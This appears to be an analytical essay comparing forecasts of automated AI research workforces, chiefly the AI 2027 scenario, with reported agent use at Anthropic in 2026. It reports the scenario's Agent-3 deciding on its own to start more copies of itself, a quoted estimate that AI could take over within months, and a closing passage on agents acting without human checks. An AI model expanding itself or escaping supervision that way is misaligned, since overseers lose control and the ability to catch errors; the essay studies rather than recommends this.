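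If OpenBrain used all its chips as efficiently as the 6% that run its current copies, it could run more than 3 million copies at 30 times human speed in March 2027. That is probably an overestimate, since its other chips are less suited to inference.

The numbers for the end of 2027 are less consistent. Dean's summary gives about a million copies, the detailed table gives 600,000, and the scenario has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 in November. Dean's multiplier is 2,000 by then, so the exact number of copies accounts for little of the uncertainty.

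Dean projected that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates about 1.7 million for OpenAI, based on the power capacity of its data centers, and probably over 1 million for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

### Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, reaches a much larger number by a shorter route. It starts from tens of millions of chips in 2027, each equivalent to an A100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100. Aschenbrenner valued an hour on such a chip at about $1. At the prices OpenAI then charged for GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens. With 30 million chips, the calculation is

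30 million chips × $1 per hour × 33,000 tokens per $1 ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, a trillion tokens an hour is equivalent to roughly 170 million people, which he rounds to 200 million. Reserving half of the chips for experiments leaves the equivalent of 100 million people. He also assumes that the best models will cost about as much per token in 2027 as in 2024, because efficiency gains will offset their larger size.

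The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of human thought. AI 2027 puts this at 10 words a second, about six times Aschenbrenner's figure. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's 100 million researchers become about 17 million. AI 2027's workforce in September 2027 is equivalent to 15 million people (300,000 copies at 50 times human speed). The two forecasts therefore imply similar amounts of thinking, although Aschenbrenner's uses half of the chips and AI 2027's uses 6%. AI 2027 assumes later and more efficient hardware.

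Aschenbrenner argued that 100 million automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, a speedup of at least tenfold, though far less than proportional to their number. He considered limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, but argued that automated researchers would get more out of that compute by choosing better experiments and making fewer errors.

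### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Training the model would take so many chips that the company could later use them to run millions of copies, which Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

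Amodei's essay doesn't include a calculation of how many copies the chips could run. He says only that "millions" matches the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He based the speed, 10 to 100 times a person's, on 2024 models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He was describing what the hardware would allow, and did not predict how many copies Anthropic would assign to its own research. Much of the essay is about medicine and economic development.

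AI 2027 uses Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe June 2027, when OpenBrain has 250,000 AI copies. That is far fewer than Amodei envisioned, but they work only on AI research and leave most of the company's chips free.

### Whether a lab would redirect its chips

A lab could quickly move most of its inference chips from customers to internal work, but it is less clear that it would want to. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that labs in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate, would release few new models and use the resources to go faster.

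Customers also pay for the chips. Dean projects that the leading company will spend $100 billion on compute in 2027 and earn $140 billion in revenue. Customers' share of compute falls from 33% to 13% in the forecast, but total compute grows so fast that they still get over 20 times as much as in 2024. OpenBrain never has to choose between its revenue and its AI workforce, though a lab whose compute grew more slowly might.

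Governments could also restrict how labs divide their compute. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) suggested requiring labs to use a minimum share of compute, for example 70%, to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The scenario includes a milder version of this effect. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2, the Chinese company that uses it progresses at half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute.

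### Whether a copy is worth a worker

AI 2027's *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* counts a system as a superhuman coder if a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A lab with 1,000 research engineers would need to be able to run 30,000 such agents, but it could meet the definition without running any of them.

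That definition refers to the speed of finishing tasks, which can be much lower than the thinking speed in the chip calculation. By Amdahl's law, if an engineer spends a tenth of a task waiting for tests, an agent that does the rest 30 times faster finishes the whole task less than 8 times faster. The scenario's coders would need faster tests as well as faster thinking, or enough other work to do while they wait.

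Cost is another difficulty. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecast, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do well on research coding tasks that take a skilled person about eight hours and involve about 500 lines of code. It argues that such a system might still be very far from doing all the coding in AI research at a reasonable cost and 30 times the speed of a lab's best engineer. Higher costs would also shrink the workforce. If each coder needed 40 copies instead of four, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies would equal 5,000 coders instead of 50,000.

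This objection applies more strongly to Aschenbrenner's method, because the method counts anything that produces 6,000 tokens an hour as a researcher. At that rate, a model that needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same result does a tenth of a researcher's work, and a model that can't do the task does none. The method works only if the models are as good as human researchers, which Aschenbrenner argues separately by extrapolating from past progress.

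### Whether copies can work together

In AI 2027, large organizations made of Agent-2 copies are not very effective, because a million copies that all have the same idea are not much better than one. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together. By June, its copies form something like a company, with divisions and managers. AI 2027 projects that such a company would have advantages over a human one, because it could copy a worker who has learned something useful or merge what several have learned.

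In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the company doesn't fully control how many copies of Agent-3 are running. A footnote explains that Agent-3 decides how to use its own computing power. It may think for longer, make several attempts and keep the best one, or start more copies of itself.

In the scenario, people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help supervise it. In June, human researchers spend most of their time trying to follow what the AIs have found, but research would still slow by 50% without the humans. Agents at Anthropic in 2026 spent most of their interactive sessions waiting for someone to answer, so the assumption that a few people can usefully direct 250,000 fast copies seems harder to defend than the chip calculation.

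### How the forecasts changed

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that AI 2027's timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began. By publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, and Lifland's for a superhuman coder was 2030. They also thought the scenario's 2027 events could plausibly unfold about five times slower or faster.

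The title of the *AI 2027* scenario caused confusion. *Comments on AI 2027*, a critique with replies from the forecasters, objected that if their medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 were right, a warning about 2027 would be proved false just before people needed it. The forecasters replied that each of them had a most likely year of roughly 2027, and that those with medians of 2028 and 2033 had not written the scenario. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, also expected slower progress than the scenario did.

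The AI 2027 team at first moved its dates later. In July 2025 it changed its forecasting model, which delayed the projected superhuman coder by about a year and a half. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with events and found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, not within 2027. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

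The dates moved earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Unlike the superhuman coder, it doesn't require a particular number of copies or speed.

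In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) slightly shortened their forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added a method based on uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then extend that trend until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. An uplift of 2 would grow to 3, then 5, then 9, with the same time between each step. This method doesn't require deciding how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace an engineer, but it relies on uplift estimates, which are very uncertain.

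The largest change in the forecasts followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In mid-August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected one in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

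## Observed use compared with the projections

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had fewer AI workers than the fictional lab in *AI 2027* has in March 2027, and Anthropic's were much less independent. Yet AI seemed to be speeding up Anthropic's progress at least as much as the scenario projected for autumn 2026. The table compares the two labs at the nearest dates with usable figures.

| | Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Scenario, January 2027 (projected) | Scenario, March 2027 (projected) |
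|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | About 30,000 on one platform (self-reported) | "Thousands" of automated researchers by March | 200,000 |
| Copies at work at a given moment | Unknown, perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 on average | Unknown | 200,000 |
| Speed relative to a person | Unknown | Unknown | 30 times |
| Work done without human direction | None fully autonomous, 26% led by AI under supervision (self-reported) | Unknown | All coding, while people guide the research |
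| Speed of overall progress because of AI | About 1.7 times (METR measured the acceleration and guessed AI's share) | 2 times | 2.5 times |

The last row converts the scenario's multipliers for algorithmic progress, 3 in January and 4 in March, into multipliers for overall progress by assuming that algorithms account for half of overall progress.

A similar column for OpenAI or Google DeepMind would say "unknown" almost everywhere.

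All 200,000 copies in the scenario are working, while most of Anthropic's 30,000 open sessions were probably waiting for a person. The scenario's workforce is about 7 times as large as Anthropic's if all open sessions count, and 40 to 200 times as large if only working agents do.

Nobody has published a general figure for how fast Anthropic's agents work compared with people, but one incident Anthropic describes allows a rough comparison. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two to three days, so Claude was 8 to 12 times as fast as a person working eight-hour days. Anthropic probably chose this example because it went well, so the typical speed may be lower. Waiting also reduces an agent's output. An agent that works ten times as fast as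 a person but waits 80% of the time does only twice as much per hour as a person who never waits.

Anthropic is furthest from the scenario's projections for March 2027 in autonomy. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore comes mostly from people working with AI.

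### Worker-equivalents

In March 2027, the scenario's copies are equivalent to 50,000 of the best coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, which works out to 1.5 million at normal speed.

To estimate something similar for Anthropic, let *N* be the number of technical staff and *U* their average uplift. With AI, they produce as much as *N* × *U* people would without it, so AI adds

*N* × (*U* − 1)

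worker-equivalents. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees. The table assumes that 2,000 of them are technical and applies three uplift figures from Anthropic's staff.

| Uplift | Source of the figure | Worker-equivalents added | With *N* = 2,000 | Scenario's 1.5 million relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | August 2025 survey | 0.5 *N* | 1,000 | 1,500 times larger |
| 4 | March 2026 poll | 3 *N* | 6,000 | 250 times larger |
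| 12 | Informal reports, autumn 2026 | 11 *N* | 22,000 | 68 times larger |

Counting all 3,500 employees as technical would raise the last figure only to 38,500. For AI to add 1.5 million worker-equivalents to a staff of 2,000, each person would need a 751-fold uplift.

These numbers help show the size of the gap, but they don't show how many people Anthropic would have to hire to replace its AI. Redwood Research distinguishes "serial" acceleration, in which everyone at a company works *X* times faster, from "parallel" acceleration, in which the company has *X* times as many people. Parallel acceleration is much less valuable because more people are harder to coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

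Suppose that making a staff *X* times larger helps only as much as making everyone √*X* times faster. An uplift of 4 would then be worth a staff 16 times larger, so AI would add the equivalent of 30,000 people to Anthropic's 2,000, not 6,000. An uplift of 12 would add the equivalent of 286,000. The scenario's 50,000 very fast coders would be worth 45 million ordinary ones. The square root is only an illustration, but any penalty for coordination raises all these estimates.

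Other errors can push the estimate down. Employees may have reported a gain in speed that is much larger than the gain in value. The formula also needs the mean uplift, but the March poll reported a median. If nine researchers have an uplift of 2 and the tenth has an uplift of 12, the median is 2, which suggests that AI adds 10 worker-equivalents when it actually adds 20.

Most of the agents need someone to give them work and check the results, so Anthropic could not assign the 6,000 or 22,000 worker-equivalents to another project as a separate workforce. The scenario's coders need much less supervision.

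### How AI 2027 has scored

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario by giving each numerical prediction for 2025 a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. They averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they didn't want to dominate the result. This gave an overall grade of about 65%, which they later raised to about 75%. Averaging the original 15 scores directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%.

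The scenario's worst misses included SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario projected for its leading company, OpenBrain. The top US labs were also closer together than predicted. They were at most about two months apart, while OpenBrain leads by three to nine months in the scenario.

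Another important measure is the length of coding tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. Progress on it was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the originally published graph, which contained an error. At the scenario's pace, models would complete tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR may have trouble checking this because Claude Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

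The authors also graded AI's effect on research as behind schedule. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of them said the score was only 17% mainly because they now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the scenario, not because they had changed their minds about how fast the uplift was growing. The same grader said that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since February. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

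Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that slower growth in compute and staff would further delay the scenario's rapid progress, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say confidently whether that progress would begin in 2027.

#### The claim that progress is ahead

Lifland and colleagues claimed in November that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz also puts progress several months ahead, but relies on the same assessment, so the two estimates are not independent.

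The November claim doesn't contradict the earlier grades, because it covers one quantity at one company in autumn 2026, while the grades covered many predictions for 2025. Models could be behind schedule on some benchmarks while AI's effect on research is ahead of schedule.

The scenario's published multipliers allow a rough check. They are 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of 2026, 3 in January 2027 and 4 in March 2027. The next table converts several values for Anthropic's overall acceleration to multipliers on algorithms, with 80% of the increase attributed to AI and algorithms again assumed to account for half of progress.

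| Overall acceleration | Speedup from AI | Implied multiplier on algorithms | When the scenario reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's plausible range) | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 1.6 | First half of 2026 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgment) | 1.7 | 2.3 | Around the turn of 2027 |
| 3 (high end of METR's plausible range) | 2.1 | 3.3 | January to March 2027 |

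By this method, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic two or three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026. Lifland and colleagues' figure of five months comes from their own modeling. At the low end of METR's range, Anthropic would be more than half a year behind. The claim that progress is ahead of AI 2027 is therefore plausible but no more certain than METR's estimate, and it is weak evidence about whether the rest of the scenario is on schedule.

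### Few agents and a large acceleration

Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different dates. The scenario doesn't reach 200,000 copies until March 2027. In January 2027, when only thousands of automated researchers are expected by March, its lab is making overall progress at twice the normal speed. In October 2026, Anthropic had perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 agents and a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times. On those two measures, it looked much like the scenario's lab in January 2027.

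Agent use at Anthropic is also growing quickly enough to reach the larger numbers. Between March and August, agents' hours relative to employees' hours doubled about every two months. At that rate, 30,000 open sessions would become 200,000 by early 2027, and 1,000 to 5,000 agents at work would become 200,000 between about June and November 2027. This is a crude extrapolation from five months of data, and the shortage of human attention could slow growth well before then.

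Other extrapolations put the later stages in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of the year. In the scenario, a model that can do all the research arrives in September. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year of November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The piece also has a section on the many skeptics.

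#### Whether a smaller number is enough

A lab may also need far fewer agents than the scenario suggests to get a similar acceleration, because the scenario's huge coding workforce makes algorithms improve only 4 times faster. In Cotra's simple model, a 4-fold speedup requires 4², or 16, times the research labor. Anthropic's implied multiplier of 2.3 requires about 5.4 times the labor, before Cotra's adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. By this measure, the scenario's March workforce contributes about three times as much labor as Anthropic's AI did in October, though it looks 68 to 1,500 times larger in worker-equivalents.

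Most of the scenario's additional coders therefore add very little. Anthropic's agents may each contribute more because experienced researchers decide what they work on, providing the judgment that the scenario's coders lack in March 2027. That advantage may not last if the number of agents grows much faster than the number of researchers. Anthropic could still benefit from 200,000 agents, because better models might find good uses for them.

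#### Whether the acceleration is too high

The acceleration could also be smaller than METR thinks, or AI could be responsible for less of it. In that case, there would be little left to explain, because a modest number of supervised agents would have had a modest effect. Bot Mutiny reports that a member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, which is a possible source of bias. It is probably not a serious problem, because METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

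How the staff estimates compare with METR's result depends on how much compute limits research. In spring 2026, Redwood Research estimated that doubling Anthropic's overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3. It understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8, and Cotra later arrived at about 10. In March, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4, and the company wrote that doubling progress would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40. Redwood was very skeptical of this claim and asked Anthropic to publish the model behind it.

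If Anthropic was right, even an uplift of 12 would fall well short of doubling the company's progress, which would make METR's result hard to explain. By contrast, under Greenblatt's rough rule and Redwood's assumption that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress almost 3 times faster, but METR's figures suggest that AI made it only 1.7 times faster. Staff may have overestimated their uplift, since an uplift of 3.5 would be enough to explain that speedup under the same rule.

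Compute could also be a tighter limit than that rule assumes. Redwood also considers a weight of 0.3 on labor, instead of 0.55, somewhat plausible. With that weight, an uplift of 12 gives a speedup of 1.7, the same as METR's central figures. The acceleration and the staff reports could then both be accurate, but this depends on the labor weight, which nobody has measured well.

The difference in dates and the low value of additional coders seem enough to explain most of the mismatch. But they don't confirm METR's estimate, because an acceleration of 1.4 with less help from AI would fit the number of agents just as well.

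### How many agents a lab could run

Anthropic ran 30,000 agents in August while also serving customers and training models, so it can run at least that many at once, and its maximum could be higher. OpenAI's 1,200 agents in one evaluation are likewise a very low minimum for how many that company could run. A lab's use of agents reflects what its staff currently find worthwhile, and the lab could change its use much faster than it could build new data centers.

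The scenario's compute forecast gives a rough idea of how much larger Anthropic's fleet could be. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic probably had over 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. If that grew as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, about fourfold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 million by August 2026. In the forecast, 300,000 copies run on 400,000 H100-equivalents, each at about 20 times human speed. At the same ratio, 6% of Anthropic's compute would run about 110,000 copies, and half of it would run more than 900,000.

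These figures are probably too high for 2026, because the forecast assumes specialized inference chips that a lab might not have until 2027. The figures also depend on the size of Anthropic's internal models. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, half of the company's compute would run more than 90,000 fast copies, far more than the 1,000 to 5,000 agents at work on average.

Outsiders can't replace these assumptions with the real breakdown. Bot Mutiny reports that METR was going to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic canceled the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject.

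#### What more chips would fix

If Anthropic moved chips from customers to its own agents, inference capacity would no longer limit the number of agent copies for some time. Staff would have less reason to ration agents or run them on smaller, cheaper models. The lost revenue would eventually make it harder to pay for the chips, but that might not matter much to a lab that expected a decisive lead within months.

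The same chips could also relieve the shortage of experiment compute if the lab used them for experiments instead of more agents. In the scenario's forecast for 2026, the leading company uses 28% of its compute for customers, 6% for experiments and 4% for AI researchers. Suppose it redirects three-quarters of the customers' share, or 21% of its total compute. Giving all of this to experiments would increase their compute to 4.5 times the original amount, and under Greenblatt's rule algorithms would improve about twice as fast. If the company used it all for agents instead, it could run about six times as many copies, but research may hardly speed up if nobody has time to direct them. A lab that redirected its chips would therefore probably use many of them for experiments, and the number of agents would rise by less than its hardware allowed.

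Even with plenty of compute, a researcher who needs the result of a month-long training run has to wait for it, however many agents are available to analyze it. A lab can shift chips from customers to research, but only the chips it has. Anthropic lists chip production, energy and connections between chips among the things that could eventually hold back AI progress.

#### What would still limit the fleet

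Testing would become harder with more agents. With ten times as many agents producing changes at the same rate, about 2,000 other changes would land in Anthropic's main codebase during a ten-minute test, instead of about 200. More computers would help run the tests, but engineers or agents would also have to redesign the system again so that changes conflicted less often. Anthropic's last redesign took less than five months, so this limit is probably temporary.

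Review is harder to expand. With ten times as many agents, even nontechnical employees would need about five working weeks to read what their agents write in one week. AI reviewers can do most of the reading, but someone still has to decide what they should look for and which risks are acceptable.

A larger fleet could also run out of useful tasks. Anthropic's staff have used Claude for long-postponed cleanup, such as the 800 fixes to the company's API. A lab has a backlog of such work, but it does the most valuable items first, so each additional agent adds less as the backlog shrinks.

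A shortage of human attention limits a lab only while it wants people to direct and check the work. The lab could tell its agents to use their own judgment instead of waiting for answers. If agents now wait 80% of the time, the same number of agents could do up to five times as much work, if there were enough chips to run them all. Much of the additional work might be wrong or unnecessary, and people would notice fewer of the errors. But a lab under pressure from a competitor could make this change in a day, and outsiders who counted its agents would see no difference.
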